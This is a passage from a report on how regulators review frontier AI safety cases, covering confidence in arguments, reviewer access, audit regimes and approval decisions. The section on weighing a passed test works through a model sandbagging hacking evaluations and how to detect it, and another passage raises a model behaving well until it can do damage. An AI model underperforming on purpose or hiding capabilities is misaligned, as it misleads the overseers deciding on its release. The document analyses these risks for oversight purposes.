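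A controlled trial would provide better evidence. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacious arguments, some with the help of the taxonomy and some without, but their 2006 paper reports only the plan. A regulator could run a simple version by having its own staff review an old safety case with ten planted faults, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim or a test that covers only part of the system. It should count how many faults each reviewer finds and how many sound steps each wrongly rejects.

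## Working out how much confidence the case deserves

An audit that finds no fatal fault doesn't prove that the argument is sound. The two people who reviewed the European airspace case probably missed several fallacies between them. Any risk figure in a safety case could rest on a mistake that nobody has noticed, so the reviewer has to allow for this before comparing the figure with the standard of proof.

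### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose the developer in the power-grid example calculates a one in a million yearly chance that its model helps someone cause a major blackout. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is the probability of harm *if the argument behind it is sound*. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the overall probability of harm has two parts:

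$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

Say the reviewer is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were unsound. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0005$$

The total risk is 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer did more analysis and cut its stated risk to one in a billion, the total would hardly change. If it instead raised the reviewer's confidence in the argument to 99%, the total would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

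A careful developer may find 5% doubt insulting. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which biomedical journals retract papers to estimate a minimum level of doubt. One statistical estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Safety cases written by firms with launch dates probably have serious flaws more often than journal articles do.

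Physicists' safety arguments have had flaws too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in just one of them would far exceed that estimate. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and got an even lower risk.

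Ord and colleagues sort such errors by whether they lie in the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. With frontier AI, the theory is a likely source of error, because nobody has a mature theory of how an AI system's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour afterwards.

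The hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for particle accelerators. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same formula and treats this number as the risk without the argument. The reviewer can therefore ask how risky they would consider a model with these capabilities if the developer had submitted no argument. The answer is still a guess, but the reviewer can compare the model with others whose records are known.

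When a developer puts the risk at one in a million, doubt about its argument should raise the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. If the stated risk is 30%, the developer can fairly reply that a flawed argument might have overstated it. A developer could also complain that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. A capable model differs from the pencil because there are plausible ways for it to help with an attack.

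### The worst case behind a confidence level

Engineers often state confidence and risk together, for example by saying they are 99% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 uses. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what failure probability someone else can safely assume from such a statement alone.

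Let the engineer be $1-x$ confident that the failure probability is below $y$. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a probability of $1-x$ that the true value is right at $y$, and a probability of $x$ that the safeguard fails every time. The expected failure probability is then

$$(1-x)\,y + x \times 1 = x + y - xy$$

With $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.001$, the result is 0.01099, or about 1.1 in 100, which is about 11 times the engineer's rate. The formula is the same as that of Ord and colleagues if harm is certain when the claim is wrong. The result can never be lower than $x$, so even 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion supports a rate no better than 1 in 100.

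The question came up at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The original requirement was that the software meant to shut down the reactor in an emergency fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of once in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be justified for the simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the less strict limit, and later tests supported it.

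Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was safe to assume. By their formula, assuming 1 in 1,000 requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. It was never clear how confident the assessors were, or how confident the regulator needed them to be.

A government study group later discussed adding a second duty to ALARP, called ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"), but nobody had adopted it by 2011. It would suit AI well because a developer would have to keep reducing both the risk and the doubt about its argument until the next step cost far too much for what it achieved.

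The bound becomes less pessimistic once a system has run without failing. Somebody who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 starts with a worst case of about 1 in 95. After 50 representative uses without a failure, the worst case improves to about 1 in 1,750, because a safeguard that always fails would have failed on the first use. This helps with faults that appear in ordinary use, but does little to address the fear that a model behaves well until it has a chance to do damage, since the first 50,000 uses of such a model might look the same as those of a safe one.

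In this example, the worst case never gets below 1 in 2,000, however long the clean record, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably do so for a very simple design with some formal verification. A switch that cuts off a model's network access might qualify, but a language model wouldn't.

The bound is too pessimistic to use as an estimate of catastrophic risk, because even a dangerous model wouldn't cause a catastrophe every time somebody used it. It is more useful for checking whether a developer has treated "99% confident" as "certain" without saying so.

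### Weighing a passed test

In the earlier example, an incapable model would fail the hacking exercises 95% of the time, and a capable model trying its best would fail them only 5% of the time. Failure, the result the developer hopes for, is therefore 19 times more likely if the model is incapable. If the model fails, a reviewer who started at 50:50 should be 95% confident that it is incapable.

Now allow for sandbagging. Say there is a 30% chance that a capable model would underperform on purpose, and that it would then always fail. The probability that a capable model fails becomes

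$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.335$$

Failure is now only 2.8 times more likely from an incapable model, and the reviewer's confidence rises from 50% to just 74%.

More exercises of the same kind can't fix this. A capable model would fail all of them at least 30% of the time, so even after a thousand exercises the ratio can't exceed about 3.3, and confidence can't exceed 77%. The developer needs evidence about sandbagging. It could train a copy of the model with rewards for solving the exercises and see whether the scores jump. If this test would expose two-thirds of sandbagging models without raising false alarms, and the scores don't jump, confidence rises to 88%.

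The final probability can also be high even when the test is weak. In a worked example by Bloomfield and Rushby, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the system is 99.5% likely to be correct, but the example's assumptions already implied a probability of 98.5% before the test. The reviewer should therefore ask for the probability before the test as well as after it.

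The 33% appears to be a slip. According to the table of inputs, an incorrect system passes 5% of the time if the test oracle is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't, so the overall figure can't be above 30%, and it works out at about 14%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily, and their point about the test still holds. But two leading experts on confidence seem to have made the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warned about.

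### Arguments that share an assumption

Developers often offer several arguments for the same claim, which can greatly increase confidence in it. If a reviewer thinks each of two independent arguments has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%.

Suppose the first argument is that the model failed the hacking exercises, and the second is that a team of security experts couldn't get useful help from it. Both assume that the model wasn't sandbagging. If the possibility of sandbagging accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points of doubt about each argument, the chance that both are unsound is about 8%. The second argument therefore reduces the doubt only from 10% to 8%, and a third that makes the same assumption would barely reduce it further.

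In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied how dependence affects combined arguments, using a safety argument that joined testing with formal verification. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their model for the testing example above, in which the software and the test oracle come from the same specification. A mistake in that specification can produce both faulty software and an oracle that passes it.

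When nobody knows how far two arguments overlap, the reviewer can still work out the lowest and highest confidence they could justify together. Bloomfield and Rushby take two arguments that each justify 49% confidence. Together the arguments justify 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they rule out exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they rule out completely different ones.

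Their way of handling doubt about independence seems too harsh, though. They combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from automated analysis of the code, which gives 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two are diverse enough, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but learning that the second argument might be redundant shouldn't reduce trust in the first. A reviewer can fall back on the stronger argument instead.

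The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider is a better model for developers. Some people feared the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists first argued that several theories predict that tiny black holes decay at once. In case those theories are wrong, they argued that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, so the ones made by cosmic rays would be dangerous too, and the Earth has survived those. In case that argument also fails, they added that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combination was much stronger than any one part, because each argument covers some of the ways the previous one could fail, though they didn't think it should settle the question.

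An AI developer could do something similar by arguing that the model can't plan an attack, that even if it could, monitoring would catch the attempt, and that even if monitoring failed, the model has no access to anything critical. The reviewer would look for whatever could defeat all three, such as one employee who controls both the monitoring and the access.

### The dispute over numbers

The invented percentages so far are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. Safety engineers disagree about whether to calculate confidence in a whole safety case this way.

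In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. They first distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability stated within it. For example, if a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the prediction deserves 95% confidence. The part of the template they examined had only seven components, but to reach 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each one. They expected that level of confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case.

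One claim was that the developer would take a dangerous system out of service within a week. To do this, the developer would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. The team's confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these figures gives about 22% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each step, gives zero.

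Bloomfield and Rushby devised both methods but no longer recommend either for general use. Under either method, confidence falls with every extra claim, whatever the argument's structure, even when the developer added the claim as further support. They now choose the formula according to how the sub-claims relate. Multiplication is exactly right for the out-of-service claim because each step depends on the one before. The table gives their results for three sub-claims that deserve 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

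| How the sub-claims relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may not overlap at all | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker two add nothing to the strongest | 90% |
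| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

So the same three judgements can produce a confidence level anywhere from about 50% to near certainty. A developer that reports only the final figure leaves out the assumption that affected it most.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. They lacked a suitable example for the other three, so the review doesn't show that those methods work.

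Bloomfield and Rushby describe a counterexample in which the safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. Reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods let 19 well-supported claims outweigh one that has almost no support. Some also give results that depend on how the developer divides up the argument. Averaging one claim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%, but if the developer splits the first into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%.

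Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the methods work. The best they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach is safe from these counterexamples because they calculate confidence only after the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that "no credible new information would change the assessment". The developer has to answer every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. It also has to consider how many residual doubts there are, since ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred aren't. A hazard list that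 deserves 0.01% confidence would fail at this stage, before any calculation. They think the example of splitting one claim into ten is contrived, because each smaller claim would normally have less evidence behind it.

This answers the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. Suppose 19 hazards of equal weight each have 99% confidence and the twentieth has 70%. A reviewer might well accept the twentieth as probably true, and the average is still 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby would say that the 70% is visible and should prompt further investigation. That is a good reason to look at the individual figures and distrust the average. They also support the new method with worked examples rather than a trial, so Graydon and Holloway's main complaint still stands.

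Few safety cases for a broad release of frontier AI could currently meet the standard of indefeasibility, because credible new information arrives every few weeks. But a reviewer can make the standard practical by asking which finding in the next six months could plausibly reverse the decision. The case is unfinished if somebody can name such a finding and the developer could look for it now.

Other ways of avoiding subjective numbers also have problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a method that reports how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. A developer that searched hard and resolved 17 out of 20 then looks worse than one that found three and resolved them all. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, so that others can reproduce the estimates.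 Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text will probably share many of their mistakes.

Refusing to use numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people understood "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the seals would perform in the cold. Rough numbers are useful when they show which doubts matter, as in the formula of Ord and colleagues, where a tenfold error in the stated risk often makes no difference. No existing method justifies approving a system that scores 95% but rejecting one that scores 94%.

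### What the reviewer can report

The reviewer can give a range, name the weakest step and say what would change the assessment. For the power-grid example, with invented figures, the report might read:

> If the developer's argument is sound, the yearly risk of a major blackout is about 1 in a million. We think the argument is 80% to 95% likely to be sound. If it isn't, we put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Overall, the risk is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500. The weakest step is the assumption that the model tried its best in the hacking exercises. If training it with rewards for high scores doesn't improve its results, our confidence in the argument would rise to 99%, and the risk would be at most about 1 in 10,000.

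Suppose the reviewer had set a limit of 1 in 5,000 before reading the case. The range includes values above and below that limit, so the developer hasn't met the standard but knows which experiment to run next. Reporting only a single figure from the middle of the range would have hidden this.

The reviewer can find the weakest step by changing one number at a time. Raising the stated risk tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, barely changes the range. Lowering confidence in the argument from 95% to 80% makes the overall risk about four times higher. The reviewer should therefore focus the remaining time on the argument.

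Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures where possible to show confidence to executives, who may have little technical background. Ord and colleagues draw a suitable one, a square with a thin black strip for the stated risk and a grey area for the chance that the argument is unsound. In the power-grid example, the grey area would cover between 5% and 20% of the square, and the black strip would be too thin to see.

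Like the team that reviewed DeepMind's case, some reviewers won't want to publish figures. They can report the same things in words if they define the words. If "fairly confident" means 80% to one reader and 99% to another, their estimates of the risk in this example will differ by a factor of about 20.

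## Choosing reviewers and securing their access

Another reviewer might have put the chance that the power-grid argument is sound at 60%, perhaps because she had seen evidence that the first reviewer hadn't. Such disagreement is less of a problem when a safety case rests on data. If a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 20 hacking exercises, anybody with the model and the exercises can run them again. But to check an engineer's opinion that the exercises resemble real attacks, a reviewer has to find out what question the engineer answered, how much she had seen of the model, and whether her colleagues agreed.

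The developer also chooses which opinions to show. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each expert who examines it has a 30% chance of wrongly finding it harmless, independently of the others. If the developer asks three experts, there is about a 3% chance that all three will find it harmless. If it asks eight, there is about a 45% chance that at least three will, and the developer can quote only three of those. Both safety cases would contain three reassuring opinions, so the reviewer needs to know how many experts the developer asked.

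Some facts are very hard to discover from outside. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months these filters hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone testing the public product during those months would probably have found the filters working.

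### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

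The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That is far more operating experience than any AI developer has, but the aircraft had changed in that time. Its permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the earlier years were weak evidence about refuelling in flight. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a duct of the same system ruptured on another Nimrod.

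BAE did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard was among them. The inquiry found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team had delegated the work to a relatively junior person and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. The team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

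In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge who led the inquiry recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had taken no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

| What happened | Review step that failed |
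|---|---|
| Everyone took 30 years of flying as proof of safety | Checking that the record applies to the system as it is now |
| BAE left 40% of the hazards open | Checking that every known doubt has an answer or an openly accepted risk |
| BAE presented unfinished work as complete | Reading the documents instead of relying on the author's presentation |
| Crews and maintenance staff took no part | Questioning the people who work with the system |
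| The project team rated the fire risk "tolerable" | Asking for the grounds behind a rating |
| The adviser signed without reading the reports | Refusing to accept a signature without evidence of the work behind it |

QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not for the company whose reports it had to check. This formal independence achieved nothing because QinetiQ didn't check the reports. A regulator that relies on an outside reviewer should therefore ask for a list of the documents the reviewer read, the questions they asked and the answers they got.

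Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He quoted a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator that the ministry set up in April 2010. One recommendation was to stop outsourcing safety cases to industry, because the consultants who wrote them often knew little about operating the aircraft. At most AI developers, by contrast, the people who write the safety cases know the system well, but outsiders who could challenge them often don't.

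### What a reviewer needs

To challenge a safety case that rests on judgement, a reviewer needs:

- skills in the subject of each claim, such as virology or power engineering, as well as in AI;
- enough time to read the evidence, ask questions and follow up the answers before the regulator has to decide;
- unredacted documents, including the developer's own internal criticism of the case;
- raw results, such as each expert's first answers and the transcripts of failed tests;
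- staff to question, including any who disagreed, without their managers in the room;
- the right to run tests of their own choosing, including on a version of the model without safeguards;
- the right to publish the conclusions and to state what they couldn't see.

METR had some of these when it reviewed Anthropic's claim about automated research that rested on a survey of 16 staff. The appendix to METR's review sets out the terms. The official review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a non-public document about its evidence. The document included the survey material, some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research, and an internal review of the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its finished reviews on 27 April.

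This access mattered because METR learned of the missing survey answer only through correspondence, and nobody could have discovered it from the published report. But METR lacked the expertise in fields such as biological weapons to investigate in depth whether AI research is a good proxy for those fields. Claude Opus 4.6 was also already on the market, so the review could not affect its release.

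Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review. METR could have indicated where Anthropic had redacted text, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR attributed this right to the review process still being a pilot, and hopes to drop it in future.

Anthropic didn't use the veto, even though the review found its evidence inadequate. A right of veto can still mislead readers who look at many reviews. If half of all reviews were critical and developers blocked four out of five of those, five out of six published reviews would be favourable. One of the terms reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Where a regulator can't abolish vetoes, it should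 at least require developers to disclose every review they commission.

METR obtained better terms for an assessment in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning models write out before answering. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) still warns that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

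SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has published the practices it follows in every assessment. It chooses its own methods, asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was insufficient. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

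SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and checks whether a model does noticeably better on the shared ones. If so, the developer may have trained the model on the shared questions. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. Regulators could copy most of these rules. But SecureBio can only request a version of the model without safeguards, while a regulator could require access to one as a condition of approval.

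### Who picks the auditor and what the auditor checks

All these reviews depended on the developer's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so. Several proposals and laws aim to make outside review routine.

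*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors examine AI companies as a whole, including how they use models internally and make safety decisions. The proposal has four assurance levels. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to particular systems. The second requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

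For now, even a good audit depends partly on the assumption that the developer is honest. The reviewer should list that assumption among the doubts about the argument, since the Nimrod handover shows the danger of an adviser accepting the author's claims without checking them. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the developer changes the model.

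Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models above a set size must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's only financial interest in the developer may be its fee, which can't depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

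The state itself gets less information. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the developer redacts the audit report itself before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. But the law gives the state no explicit right to see the full report, so officials may have to rely on an auditor's conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it.

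On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The National Law Review describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports. The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish the results.

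| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the auditor checks | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable one; other ways of paying them need urgent study | The company's safety claims, and its practices against its own policies, regulations and best practice | The board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, see the full report |
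| Illinois law | The developer picks and pays | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general can sue over breaches of the law |
| White House accord | The developer picks; the accord sets no rules on payment | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |

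Only the first of these clearly covers whether the developer's safety claims are true. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, while DLA Piper says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. Either way, the audit checks compliance. An auditor could confirm that a developer had surveyed its staff before each release, as its framework promised, even if the survey couldn't support the developer's conclusion.

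Compliance audits still have some value. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic's biological filters ran on all its traffic might have found the gap on the feedback platforms months earlier. A competent auditor can answer that kind of question with near certainty, which isn't possible for the question of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. A regulator could rely on outside auditors to check compliance and keep enough experts on staff to judge dangerous capabilities.

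The penalties under Illinois's law are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and they are trivial for the largest developers. A bad audit probably harms a developer mainly through embarrassment, which the developer can reduce by redacting.

The accord might be more enforceable than it looks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish the companies for breaking their promises because they made them publicly. It also raises two questions that nobody has answered: what happens if a new developer never signs, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

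Cato approves of letting developers choose their auditors, because government licensing could become slow and prescriptive. But an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, offers a compromise. DLA Piper reports that it would have the federal government license auditors and let developers hire from among them. This would exclude incompetent auditors, but developers could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

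A regulator could solve that problem by assigning the auditor and paying it from a levy on developers. Illinois already lets its emergency agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so the levy would need little new administration.

### Objections to outside review

A full audit with internal documents would take longer than the four person-months spent on the DeepMind review, but even several times that much work would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Developers may still object to the cost, but exempting small companies, as Illinois does, deals with most of the cases where it would be a burden.

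Delay is a more serious objection. If METR's seven-week review had come before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have lost a good part of the model's useful life. But some of that work can be done before the model is finished. METR could have criticised the survey questions before anyone answered them, which would also have prevented several of the faults it found. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reviewing major changes as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing ones automatically.

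A regulator could also embed evaluators in the company while it develops a model. They would see failed experiments and internal arguments that might be left out of the safety case, and they could ask for a missing test while there was still time to run it. But evaluators who spend every day with a development team may start to share its assumptions, and a developer that hires them can also dismiss them. The regulator should therefore employ them itself and move them between companies. They should report serious problems directly to the regulator, which can then decide whether to halt the work.

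Developers are right that some material has to stay secret. A full account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon, and a competitor could learn a lot from training records. But companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The need for secrecy therefore justifies restricting what the auditor publishes, but rarely justifies withholding material from the auditor or the regulator.

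The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that there is roughly a year and a half to build the auditing capacity Illinois will need. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them already work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, which would protect independence but make the shortage worse at first. They also suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, which would help combine scarce skills but wouldn't add experts.

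A regulator can make the most of its experts by giving them the weakest step of each argument and leaving routine checks to others. For a few questions, every qualified reviewer may have ties to a developer. The regulator should then appoint one of them, disclose the conflict, and add a second reviewer with different ties, rather than accept an independent reviewer who can't follow the argument.

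The last objection is that developers will eventually capture their auditors. Even an auditor who takes no money from the developer needs its permission to see the next model, though a legal right of access would remove that dependence. Auditors may also hope for a job at the company, and people who work in a small field for years tend to become friends.

Government reviewers can be captured by politicians as well as companies. Cato warns that the accord's vague limits give the executive wide scope to punish developers with little justification. The same scope can let an official favour a developer with friends in office. Publishing the reasons for each verdict makes both abuses easier to detect.

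Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It could have a second team repeat a random tenth of all audits without seeing the first team's report, and publish the serious problems that only the second team found.

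## Deciding whether to accept, attach conditions, ask for more or refuse

After the reviewers finish, an official at the regulator decides what the developer may do. She can accept the safety case, accept it with conditions, ask for more evidence, or refuse it.

The regulator should accept a case that meets the standard of proof for everything the developer wants to do, provided that someone has openly accepted the risk from each remaining doubt. She can attach conditions when the case would meet the standard for only part of what the developer wants to do. For example, if the developer has shown that its model is safe when 50 vetted researchers use it, but not when the public does, she can approve it for the researchers. A condition has to close the gap in the argument, and the regulator has to be able to tell if the developer breaks it, so a promise to "continue to take safety seriously"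 is not enough.

Asking for more makes sense when the regulator can name evidence that the developer could get and that might change her decision. Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 was a good candidate, since METR thought the conclusion was right, found the support inadequate and could list what would improve it. The request should state what result would be good enough, or the developer may run the test and then learn that the regulator wanted a higher score. Officials can also use requests to avoid deciding, because asking for one more study is easier to defend than a yes or a no. She can guard against this by sending a single list and adding to it only when the developer's answer raises a new problem.

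The regulator should refuse a safety case that falls short if no obtainable evidence or enforceable condition would fix the problem in time. She should also refuse a developer that has concealed results, because most conditions depend on the developer's own reports.

### Where expected cost stops helping

One way to decide is to compare expected costs. In an invented example, a disaster would do $10 billion of harm, and a month's delay would cost $20 million but give the developer time to remove the risk completely. If the chance of disaster is 5 in 10,000, releasing now has an expected harm of $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so by this comparison the developer should release. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 million and the developer should wait. The threshold is 1 in 500, where the expected harm equals the $20 million cost of delay.

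The same safety case can produce both risk figures. In the earlier example, 5% doubt about the argument raised the stated risk from one in a million to about 5 in 10,000, because the reviewer guessed that an unsound argument would mean a risk of 1 in 100. If the guess had been 1 in 5, the total would have been about 1 in 100. Nobody has data to show which guess is better, so an official who wants the release to go ahead can pick the lower one, and her calculation will look just as rigorous.

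An economist might tell her to average the two guesses. With equal weights, the expected harm is about $52 million, so she should wait. Waiting is better whenever she gives the higher guess a weight of more than about 16%, so she doesn't have to know which guess is right. But she still has to judge whether the higher one deserves that much weight.

Expected cost also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. If she wrongly delays the model, she wastes $20 million but can approve it next month, whereas she can't undo a wrong approval once the developer has published the model for anyone to copy. She will also face this kind of decision many times, and if 20 models a year each carry a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of at least one disaster in the year is about 18%.

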